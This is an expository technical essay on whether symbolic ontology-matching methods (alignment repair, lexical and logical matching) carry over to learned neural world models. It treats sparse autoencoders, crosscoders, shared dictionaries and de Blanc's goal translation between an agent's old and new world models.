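# Which assumptions of symbolic ontology matching fail for learned neural world models

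## What symbolic ontology matching requires and what a learned world model contains

Ontology matching is the task of finding which terms in one formal vocabulary correspond to terms in another. Jiménez-Ruiz, Meilicke and colleagues, in *Evaluating Mapping Repair Systems with Large Biomedical Ontologies*, give the example of heart muscle, which is called "Myocardium" in the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus and "Cardiac Muscle Tissue" in the Foundational Model of Anatomy. Different groups of experts built the two vocabularies, and each has more than 60,000 classes. A program that uses both needs links between corresponding terms, and writing them all by hand would be tedious.

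A neural network that has learned to predict its surroundings also holds knowledge about them, and two such networks can hold it in different forms. How to translate between them matters in AI safety, because a goal that people state in the terms of one model may have to guide a system that runs on another. Ontology matching is the natural place to look for methods. Those methods grew up around vocabularies that people wrote, though, and they lean on things that people put there. (The word "alignment" in this field means a set of links between two vocabularies. It has nothing to do with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.)

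### Ontologies and alignments

*Ontology matching tutorial* (Euzenat and Shvaiko, 2014) describes an ontology as a vocabulary for some domain plus a specification of what its terms mean. The vocabulary contains classes such as Gem, relations such as "is made of", and individuals such as one particular stone. A fully formal specification consists of axioms, which are sentences in a logical language that restrict how the terms apply, such as "every diamond is a gem". The tutorial also counts glossaries, thesauri and database schemas as ontologies, with fully axiomatised theories at the most formal end of the range.

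A correspondence is a triple (e, e′, r), where e is an entity of one ontology, e′ is an entity of the other, and r is the relation between them, such as equivalence, "is a kind of", or disjointness (having no members in common). An alignment is a set of correspondences, and matching is the process that produces it. Many systems also attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each correspondence. Shvaiko and Euzenat (2008), in *Ten Challenges for Ontology Matching*, give the example of two shop catalogues, one with a section "Photo and Cameras" and the other with "Cameras and Photo". A matcher might give their equivalence a confidence of 0.67 and keep it because the cut-off is 0.55. The field's standard glossary, Ontology Matching's *Terminology*, defines an anchor as a correspondence that is usually needed before other work, including further matching, can start.

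*Ontology alignments*, by the French research group Exmo, gives alignments a precise logical meaning. A model of an ontology is a collection of objects and a choice of which objects fall under which class, such that every axiom is true. Given a model of each ontology, a function maps both collections into a common one. The alignment holds if, in the common collection, each pair of entities stands in the relation that its correspondence names. Each new correspondence therefore excludes any pairs of models that do not satisfy it.

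### The diamond example

For example, suppose Ontology 1 has two axioms: Diamond is a kind of Gem, and no Gem is a Tool. Ontology 2 has one axiom, that IndustrialDiamond is a kind of Abrasive. A matcher proposes two correspondences between them that each look sensible alone: "IndustrialDiamond is a kind of Diamond" and "Abrasive is a kind of Tool".

A reasoner, a program that derives the consequences of axioms, now merges everything and follows the chains (⊑ stands for "is a kind of"):

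IndustrialDiamond ⊑ Diamond ⊑ Gem

IndustrialDiamond ⊑ Abrasive ⊑ Tool

Any industrial diamond would have to be a gem and a tool at once, and ontology 1 forbids that. The class can have no members. Logicians call such a class unsatisfiable, and they call an alignment incoherent if it makes a class unsatisfiable that was satisfiable before. In the notation of Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues, an alignment M is incoherent if for some class A

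O₁ ∪ O₂ ⊭ A ⊑ ⊥, but O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ M ⊨ A ⊑ ⊥,

where ⊨ means "entails" and ⊥ is the empty class.

Incoherence differs from inconsistency. The merged diamond ontology is consistent, since a world without industrial diamonds satisfies all its axioms. It becomes inconsistent only when someone adds an individual, such as the stone on a particular drill bit, and declares it an IndustrialDiamond.

A repair is a set of correspondences whose removal restores coherence. Removing both correspondences would work here, but a diagnosis is a repair that contains no unnecessary correspondences, so it removes only one. Logic does not determine which one, so repair programs use confidence. Alcomo, in the version that Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues tested, goes through the correspondences from the most to the least confident and leaves out any that conflicts with one it has already kept. LogMap, a matcher with its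 own repair module, looks for the smallest repairs and picks the one with the least total confidence. If "Abrasive is a kind of Tool" has confidence 0.9 and "IndustrialDiamond is a kind of Diamond" has 0.7, both programs remove the second. A jeweller would probably object that the real mistake is the axiom that every diamond is a gem. Repair cannot change that axiom, because it takes the two ontologies as given and revises only the correspondences.

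The pattern is common in practice. *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics* (2013) examined the output of matchers that competed on large biomedical ontologies and traced most of the incoherence to disjointness axioms like "no Gem is a Tool". Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues reran the 2012 round of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), a yearly contest for matching systems. The matcher ServOMap had proposed 4,932 one-way correspondences between the two catalogues with the heart-muscle entries, and these left 48,743 classes, 27% of the total, without possible members. After Alcomo removed 97 of the correspondences, only nine such classes remained. The F-score, which measures agreement with a reference list of correspondences, was 0.819 before the repair and 0.820 after it. The reasoner had found, without a reference list, a serious fault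 that comparison with the list could not show.

### Four assumptions

The diamond example relies on four things.

1. Discrete entities. One can list the classes of both ontologies: Diamond, Gem, Tool, IndustrialDiamond, Abrasive.
2. Readable labels. The string "IndustrialDiamond" contains "Diamond", which is a good hint that the classes are related.
3. Explicit axioms. Somebody wrote down that no Gem is a Tool.
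4. Checkable entailment. A reasoner can derive from the axioms and the alignment that IndustrialDiamond is empty.

The definition of the output requires only discrete entities. A correspondence is a triple, and each of its first two places must hold a definite entity. The entity does not need a readable name ("class 17" would do), and under the glossary's definition it can be a whole formula as well as a simple class. According to Exmo, however, most matchers link named entities and only rarely compound terms.

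Lexical matchers need labels because they compare names. One such method counts the letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one name into another. Going from "NKN" to "Nikon" takes two insertions, and dividing by the five letters of the longer name gives a distance of 0.4. Such tests take little compute but easily produce false matches. In Euzenat and Shvaiko's examples, a rule that compares the beginnings of words links "net" to "network" but also "hot" to "hotel". Structural matchers use a class's neighbours in the hierarchy. Extensional matchers compare members, on the assumption that two classes containing the same books, for example, probably mean the same thing whatever their names are.

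Semantic matchers use axioms and entailment from the start. S-Match translates both ontologies into propositional logic and decides whether a relation holds by testing whether a formula is valid. But it gets part of that logic by looking up labels in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Existing systems therefore rely on several of these assumptions at once, and a method that looks purely logical may still depend on names.

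Experiments can partly show how far matching can go without names. In the pharmacogenomics track of OAEI (2025), systems had to match records that link items such as a drug and a genetic factor. The records themselves seldom have names. LogMap matched none of them until the organisers supplied labels, and changing the records' neighbours then made no difference to its answers. Another system, Matcha, ran out of memory on the full task but could match records without labels in trials with only two records. This is a very small success, but it shows that the dependence on labels is a property of particular programs.

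*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), which compares formal versions of legal texts, lists the signals that matchers use: labels, hierarchy, instances and axioms. It describes these as what a curated ontology supplies, and curation means that someone included them on purpose.

Often they did so incompletely. Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, examined two vocabularies that UK government bodies use for real data: the Information Exchange Standard (IES), for defence and national security, and the Higher Quality Data Model (HQDM), which underlies the country's National Digital Twin. IES has 511 classes and no disjointness axioms. An alignment between two vocabularies like that would pass the diamond test almost whatever it contained, because neither vocabulary declares any two classes incompatible. HQDM has 14 disjointness axioms, but 39 of its 229 classes are unsatisfiable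 even before it is aligned to anything.

Rovai then took 13 "close matches" that experts had drawn up between the two vocabularies and read each as a strict equivalence. The merged ontology was consistent, so it passed the check that most users run. It also emptied 100 further classes, among them Witness and Customer, and it entailed 218 statements about one vocabulary or the other that neither standard contains, such as that every Investigation is a State. The 100 empty classes came from a single link, which equated the IES class EventParticipant with an HQDM class that was already empty. Rovai weakened that link instead of deleting it, so that an EventParticipant became merely a kind of HQDM "state", one step higher in the hierarchy, and all 100 classes became satisfiable again. (Weakening would not rescue the diamonds. Replacing Diamond by its parent class Gem leaves the clash exactly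 where it was.)

Many matchers also fail to produce coherent alignments. The contest's anatomy task, which OAEI (2026) is running again, involves matching 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 of human anatomy, which gives about nine million candidate pairs. In the OAEI (2025) results for this task, only four of eleven entries, all versions of LogMap, produced coherent alignments. Matcha, which had the highest F-score at 0.941, was not among them.

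Working ontologies do not fully meet all four assumptions, so it would be unfair to demand that a neural network do so. But a curator can fill a gap in an ontology. Shvaiko and Euzenat mention adding missing axioms by hand as a normal preparation for matching, and a curator could add "no Person is a Place" to IES in the language IES already uses. With a neural network, it is unclear what such a sentence would be about.

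### What a learned world model contains

"World model" has several meanings. In computer vision it often means a video generator, while in reinforcement learning it means a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both uses and defines a world model, at its core, as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

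*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) gives a more exact version. At time t the system has a history hₜ of everything it has observed and done. An encoder turns this history into a state zₜ = enc(hₜ), called "latent" because the system infers it and never observes it directly. A second component gives p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), the probability of each possible next latent state after action aₜ. Kim sets three conditions. The latent state must summarise something beyond the current observation, change over time in a way that helps predict what comes next, and reflect the consequences of actions. If a ball has rolled behind a sofa, the current camera image no longer shows it, but a good latent state still has to carry the information that the ball is there and that pushing the sofa will hit it.

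What else the state contains depends on how the model was trained. A model trained to reconstruct every frame has to retain the pattern on the wallpaper. MuZero, a system that learned to play games, uses its latent states to predict values and rewards, and was not trained to reconstruct frames. Two good models of the same room may therefore retain different facts about it. This limits translation, because no translation can recover a fact that the source model did not retain.

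A latent state is a vector, or list of numbers. For each input, every layer of a network computes a vector called its activation, with one number for each artificial neuron. A single neuron occasionally corresponds to something like an entity in an ontology. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Many others respond to unrelated mixtures, and in large language models it seems rare for a neuron to match one clean property. In some layers the individual numbers have no special meaning, because one can multiply the activation by any invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹, and the network will compute exactly the same function from different numbers.

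Researchers therefore often look for directions in the space of activations. On this view, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and each feature i has a direction wᵢ. If the features have strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is the weighted sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

The definition of a feature is less settled than this formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues consider three options. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". "Any property that people can understand" is too narrow, because a network might learn chemistry that nobody understands yet. They lean towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron", but admit that this is slightly circular and advise against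 committing to a definition too early. An ontology does not have this problem, because its entities are whatever its list of classes contains.

### Superposition

A layer with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but a network may have use for many more features than that. Superposition means storing more features than the layer has dimensions, along directions that overlap.

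Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how superposition works. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the three arrows are at 120 degrees to each other. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in small networks they had trained, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through it in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. In coordinates, the arrows are (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), and the dot product of any two is −0.5. We can read off a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow and replacing a negative result with zero. Networks commonly do this replacement with a function named ReLU.

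| Active features (strength 1) | Activation | Dot products | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is read correctly, because its interference with the other two is negative and the cut-off removes it. When two features are active, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as when none are active, so no decoder can distinguish these two cases. A better decoder can identify the pairs if each feature is simply on or off, because the eight possible combinations then land on seven different points and each pair has its own.

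The scheme works well when features are rare. Suppose each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then among inputs with any active feature, only about one in a hundred has more than one, and the simple reading is exact on the rest. Storing just two features at right angles would avoid interference but lose the third. Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in small networks. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were common. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Higher dimensions leave room for many more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues studied tiny networks with artificial data, and they say it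 is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

Features can still be discrete under superposition. The plane with the three arrows contains exactly three features, which can be counted just as three classes can. But an observer who sees only the activations sees points in a plane, with nothing to mark where the arrows are. In a trained network, the features are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues stress, so researchers have to estimate them. They can do this with sparse autoencoders, for instance, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some structure may not consist of single directions. In some language models, for example, the days of the week lie around a circle in a plane.

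The estimated directions are also unlabelled, and the weights contain no sentence of the form "no Gem is a Tool". But an investigator can give the model inputs, alter a latent state and see how the prediction changes.

### Carrying a goal across

Ontology alignments are usually used to merge databases or translate queries. For learned world models, the pressing use is to transfer goals from one model to another. De Blanc (2011) formulated this problem mathematically in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses "ontology" more broadly than the matching field does, to mean any model an agent has of its environment. In his example, an agent models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, the goal refers to objects that the new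 model may not contain.

Let S₀ be the set of states of the old model, model 0, and S₁ the set of states of the new one, model 1. A goal is a utility function U: S₀ → ℝ, which assigns a number to each state of model 0, higher for better states. It assigns nothing to the states of model 1. Suppose, however, that one has a translation map φ: S₁ → S₀, which takes each state of model 1 to the state of model 0 that describes the same situation. Then the translated goal is U∘φ, defined by

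(U∘φ)(s) = U(φ(s)) for every state s of model 1.

The map φ runs from the new model back to the old one because the agent predicts a state in its new terms, then finds the old description of that state and evaluates it with U. The map may also be probabilistic, in which case φ(s) is a probability distribution over old states and the value of s is the average of U over that distribution.

This requires more than an alignment normally contains, because an alignment can leave entities out, whereas φ has to return something for every state of model 1. The matcher's choices also affect the goal, even when each possible alignment is coherent. For example, an agent might have the goal of collecting Diamonds, as ontology 1 defines them, but receive observations in the terms of ontology 2. If the repair step keeps "IndustrialDiamond is a kind of Diamond", the agent counts industrial diamonds as successes.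 If the repair step drops that link to keep "Abrasive is a kind of Tool", the agent has no reason to collect industrial diamonds.

People can seldom write φ down by inspecting a learned model's states. De Blanc noted that programmers may not understand an ontology that an agent has learned from experience, and he proposed searching for the φ under which each model best simulates the other. The formula U∘φ does not help with this search, because any φ yields a well-formed goal. Suppose model 0 has two states of a vault door, closed with utility 1 and open with utility 0, and model 1 has three states, a, b and c. There are eight functions from {a, b, c} to {closed, open}, and together they yield every possible way of marking a, b and c as good or bad, including the one that rewards the agent for leaving the vault open. Choosing the correct translation requires evidence about φ. A real latent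 state is a vector of many continuous numbers, so the number of possible maps is unlimited.

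## The view that learned concepts can be extracted and then matched

An alignment by definition needs only discrete entities, so one response to learned world models is to keep the definition and count learned features as entities. This means extracting a list of features from each network, treating each feature as a matcher treats a class, and looking for pairs. Labels and axioms can be added later, but they are optional.

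Extracting learned concepts is worth trying because superposition hides features without necessarily destroying them. Shi and colleagues review the theory of when they can be recovered. A single linear readout requires a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that search for a small set of features that explains the activations require a width roughly proportional to that number. Both results assume that the feature directions are already known.

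Networks also provide far more evidence about instances than ontologies do. An extensional matcher can use only the books that people have already filed under the two classes it compares, whereas someone matching two networks can run both on the same million words and record when, and how strongly, each feature is active.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is itself a small neural network. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths:

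f(x) = ReLU(W x + b)

There is one strength fᵢ for each entry in a dictionary, and the dictionary usually has many times more entries than x has numbers. Each entry has a direction dᵢ, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of these directions:

x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + c

where c is a constant vector. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make the following loss small on average, in the version that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, use:

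‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The sum is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

The three arrows at 120 degrees show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount does not move the activation. Strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) therefore give the same point and have the same reconstruction loss. But the penalty is 2λ for (1, 1, 0) and 5λ for (2, 2, 1), so training favours the explanation with two features. Many recent autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each input.

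Researchers call the entries "latents" or just "features". Here, "entry" means what the autoencoder learned and "feature" means what the network represents, because the main question about this view is whether the two coincide. Some evidence suggests that entries capture something common to different models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared which items count as neighbours in two models, and the models usually agreed more when the comparison used sparse strengths instead of raw activations. The gain was most consistent between models of different kinds, such as image and text models.

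### Pairing two dictionaries

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model learn directions in the same space. One can therefore compare a direction from each by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The remaining problem is to choose which directions to pair.

Suppose entry A₁ has similarity 0.9 with B₁ and 0.8 with B₂, while A₂ has 0.8 with B₁ and 0.1 with B₂. A greedy rule, like the one-to-one method in *Semantic Convergence* (2025), matches the most similar pair first. It matches A₁ with B₁, which leaves A₂ with B₂ and gives a total similarity of 1.0. Matching A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁ gives 1.6. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total without trying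 every possibility.

The algorithm gives every entry a partner, even if the match is poor, so a cut-off is needed to remove weak matches. Paulo and Belrose call an entry shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both, and they call all other entries orphans. An ontology matcher similarly applies a confidence cut-off, and its equivalent of an orphan is an entity without a correspondence.

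Directions can't be compared between different models, because their layers can have different widths and their coordinates have no common meaning. Researchers instead compare activity on the same inputs. *Towards Universality* (2024) ran a million tokens, or word pieces, through Pythia and Mamba, two language models with different architectures. Each model's dictionary had 24,576 entries. The study used extensional matching with degrees of membership, pairing each Pythia entry with the Mamba entry whose strengths correlated best with its own.

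Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired entries the same way and found that some had no good partner and others had the same best partner. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and kept only pairs whose entries shared a keyword among their five strongest tokens. This keyword test is a small lexical matcher, so the method still relied partly on readable strings.

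Comparing dictionary entries by direction and comparing them by when they are active can give different results. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that the two measures were highly correlated in two GPT-2 dictionaries, over the range that mattered for its experiments. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) followed one dictionary through training and found matching by direction nearly useless, because even the random starting directions had a matched similarity of 0.895 with the finished ones. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved that two entries can point the same way and never be active together, or lie at right angles and always be active together.

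They also give a reason to prefer co-activation. If the rest of the network acts on the layer as a fixed linear map, then

similarity of effects = co-activation × cosine of the two directions after the map.

A cosine is at most 1, so entries that are rarely active together cannot have similar effects on the output. Entries that are active together can still push the output in different directions. Real networks are not linear, so the formula is an approximation.

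One-to-one pairing also can't fully match a concept that one dictionary splits into several entries. Suppose dictionary A has one entry for family words, while dictionary B has an entry for parents, with 70% of the activity, and another for siblings, with 30%. The best one-to-one pairing matches "family" to "parents" and leaves "siblings" unmatched. Including both requires a complex correspondence, which links an entity to a combination of entities.

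Suvorikova and colleagues obtain something like this from optimal transport. They give each entry a weight, its share of the dictionary's total squared activity, and look for a plan that moves all the weight from A to B and favors moves between entries that are active together. In the ideal version of the family example, the plan sends 70% of the weight to "parents" and 30% to "siblings". They also compared two dictionaries of a tiny model of children's stories, each with an entry for "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of one entry's weight to the other, but that made up only 54.76% of the receiving entry's weight. This resembles "is a kind of" more than equivalence, although they caution that such fractions do not establish that two entries mean the same thing.

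### Crosscoders

One can also avoid pairing altogether by training a single dictionary on both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call this a crosscoder. For each input it takes the activations xᴬ and xᴮ of the two models, adds the outputs of two encoders, and computes one list of strengths:

f = ReLU(Wᴬxᴬ + Wᴮxᴮ + b)

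Two decoders then rebuild xᴬ and xᴮ from that list. The loss is the sum of both reconstruction errors and a penalty λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖). Each entry has one strength and two directions, one per model, so it pairs the two directions from the start, on the basis that they are active on the same inputs.

An entry can also belong to one model alone. The ratio ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) is about 0.5 for a shared entry and close to 1 for an entry that contributes only to model A. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. Of a million entries, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. An ontology matcher leaves unmatched entities out of the alignment, but they are the main result for someone checking what fine-tuning changed.

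Most of these exclusive entries were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because an exclusive entry reduces the error in only one model, while a shared entry reduces it in two. When the dictionary is too small to represent everything, an exclusive entry therefore has to be active often to be worth including, and it ends up mixing unrelated things. They made some entries always shared and gave them a lower penalty, so that these would represent what the models have in common. The exclusive entries then became easier to interpret. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* to compare models before and after preference training, and noted that sparsity pressure can also produce spurious exclusive entries.

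*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to compare models with different architectures this way. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 entries that leaned most towards Llama had an average ratio of only 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for exclusive entries and cut those off from the other model. One Qwen entry controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a Llama entry controlled claims of American superiority. On artificial data with known answers, the reserved entries recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts, but usually also misidentified more shared concepts as exclusive. They chose the 5% in advance, so it does not measure how many concepts the models fail to share.

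Two models in a crosscoder agree partly by construction, because both receive the same summed strengths. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish two properties that this built-in agreement can hide. Translation is the ability to encode an activation of model A and decode it into the matching activation of model B. Concept consistency means that encoding each model's activation alone gives the same strengths. The researchers found that having one property does not reliably bring the other, and that a crosscoder's separate encoders generally achieve neither.

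Dhimoila and colleagues also tested how much the methods depend on paired inputs. Without any pairs, training to match only the overall distributions failed to align real models on individual inputs. Pairing as little as 1% of the data was enough to fix this. These pairs serve as anchors, but they link two activations for the same input, whereas an ontology matcher's anchors link two concepts.

### SharedSAE

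Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, built a shared dictionary whose encoders can work alone. They trained it on four base language models from different developers (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B). These models split text into tokens differently. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". The researchers therefore recorded activations at points in each text where all four models had covered the same characters. They used a layer about 85% of the way through each model and collected activations at 4 million positions in English educational web pages.

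The dictionary has 32,768 entries, of which 128 can be active at once. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. In about half of the training steps, the active entries are selected by adding up the strengths that all four encoders assign to each entry. These strengths are first scaled to equal size, since Gemma's much larger activations would otherwise supply 93% of the total. In the other steps, one randomly chosen model's encoder determines the entries for all four, so that every encoder learns to select entries without the others. Each decoder is trained to rebuild its model's activation from that model's own strengths and also from each other model's strengths.

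For the main audit, Ognev and colleagues made each encoder's selection separately, because a joint selection guarantees some agreement. They compared the result with four separately trained dictionaries. They matched each dictionary entry to its best-correlated partner, even if another entry already had that partner, so no one-to-one assignment could have done better.

| | Shared dictionary | Separate dictionaries |
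|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained, average | 80.3% | 83.1% |
| Correlation of an entry's strengths across models, median | 0.785 | 0.428 |
| Entries with a correlation above 0.5 | 86% | 35% |
| Positions in common among an entry's 50 strongest, median | 31.5 | 13.5 |

The shared dictionary thus lost little accuracy, keeping 96.6% of the variance that the separate ones explained. A crosscoder trained for comparison explained 57.4% when each model was used alone. On average, all four models independently selected 59 of the same 128 entries for a given position. On Wikipedia text, which was not in the dictionary's training data, the median correlation was still 0.72.

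The agreement between models could simply reflect training that rewards it. To address this objection, Ognev and colleagues left one model out, trained the dictionary on the other three, froze it, and then fitted only an encoder and decoder for the omitted model. The median correlation was again 0.785, so the frozen entries evidently suit a model that was not used to train them. But the new encoder learned from the entries selected for the other models, so the test does not show that the omitted model would have produced the same entries by itself.

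The best evidence for the extraction view is probably that a shared dictionary of concepts predicts one model's activations from another's better than a direct map does. A carefully tuned linear map between the raw activations of two models explained 61.0% of the target's variance on average. The shared dictionary explained 72.6% and did better for all twelve ordered pairs of models. However, the dictionary was also given the overall size of the target model's response to each input. In an earlier version, replacing this information with a fixed scale lowered the explained variance by about six percentage points, which is half the advantage.

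That earlier version also shows how consistency differs from translation. When Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement to rebuild one model from another's strengths, the median correlation fell only from 0.874 to 0.698, but the variance explained across models fell from 60.2% to 4.2%.

Almost no entry belonged to a single model. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 entries seemed to, but with 100,000 tokens only 305 of these still did. After further checks on the encoders' pre-selection responses, the team found 24 entries, 0.07% of the dictionary, that responded in one model only, 21 of them in Gemma. This does not establish that the four models have nearly identical concepts, because training gives little reward to an entry that helps only one model, and a private concept may therefore be missing from the dictionary. A crosscoder with space reserved for model-specific entries has the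 opposite bias. For now, the number of unmatched concepts depends heavily on the method of counting.

A shared entry is also not quite a shared concept. The dictionary contains two separate entries for the word "United". A description written for an entry in one model often fits the others, but strengthening the same entry in two models promotes only partly overlapping sets of words. The results come only from small models and English text, and mainly from one depth.

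### The dictionary and the training run

All these methods take the dictionary as given. This would be reasonable for an ontology, whose classes are listed before matching starts. But a dictionary is learned in a training run with random starting values and a chosen size and sparsity. The extraction view can be right only if the dictionary's entries reflect the model rather than these starting values and choices.

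An orphan, meaning a dictionary entry with no match in the other model's dictionary, doesn't by itself show that the two models differ. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained on the same layer, with the same data in the same order, had only 42% of their entries in common. Ognev and colleagues found a milder mismatch between two Qwen3 dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, where the median correlation was 0.77. Some of the mismatch between dictionaries of different models must therefore come from the dictionary training runs.

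Joint training removes the need to pair dictionaries, but it still produces only one of many possible dictionaries. Three runs of SharedSAE explained the same share of variance to within 0.3 percentage points, so they were equally accurate, but they may still have divided the activations into different entries. A goal that refers to one of those entries could then depend on the random seed.

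## The view that shared structure is enough without labels

The entries of a learned dictionary depend partly on the training run, so one might prefer to compare two models as wholes, without dictionaries. On this view, a state in one world model corresponds to whichever state in the other has the same relations to the states around it, and finding that state requires no names or list of concepts. Similarly, someone with two maps of the same town, in scripts she cannot read, can still match them by the layout of the streets.

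### Matching two models by simulation

De Blanc worked out a version of this in 2011 for models small enough to write down in full. In a finite-state model, the agent takes an action from a fixed list, the hidden state changes, and the agent receives a sensor reading from another fixed list. Chance can affect both the new state and the reading, so tables of probabilities describe the whole model. For each action a, the entry in row i and column j of the transition matrix T(a) is the probability that the action takes the model from state j to state i. A sensor matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

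The translation map φ, in its probabilistic form, is a matrix too, with a column for each new state and a row for each old state. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their state labels. If the models are identical except for their labels, φ should relabel the states, and if they are almost identical, φ should come close to a relabeling. He also added a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse.

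Each model should then be able to simulate the other. Given a state of the new model and an action a, the new model predicts the next state directly with T₁(a). One can also translate the state into the old model with φ, apply the action there with T₀(a), and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the two predictions are about the same, so φ⁻¹T₀(a)φ should be close to T₁(a). In the other direction, φT₁(a)φ⁻¹ should be close to T₀(a). The models should also predict the same sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

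The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero when the two are equal, and large when q gives little probability to something that p makes likely. For two matrices, one adds up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps minimises

Σₐ D(T₁(a) ‖ φ⁻¹T₀(a)φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀(a) ‖ φT₁(a)φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

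(The two sensor terms follow de Blanc's text because his printed formula uses φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹, whose dimensions do not match.) He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and makes small changes that lower the sum until none lowers it further.

### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a four-cell corridor. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor distinguishes the left end, the right end, and anywhere in between. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

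Ten runs of the search ended in several different local optima, and the best had this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends map to the ends, and the new middle cell is split almost evenly between the two old inner cells.

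The simulation is still imperfect. A step to the right from the new middle cell always leads to new cell 4. On the detour, the agent starts in old cell 2 or 3, steps to old cell 3 or 4, and translates back with φ⁻¹, which sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715. The detour therefore gives new cell 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or 0.36, which adds −log 0.36, about 1.0, to the sum. No pair of maps can bring the sum to zero, because a four-cell model cannot fully simulate a five-cell one.

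Translating a goal now takes one multiplication. The goal "right end" gives utility 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the others. The translated goal U∘φ is the bottom row of the table, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent's goal is still to be at the right end, as intended.

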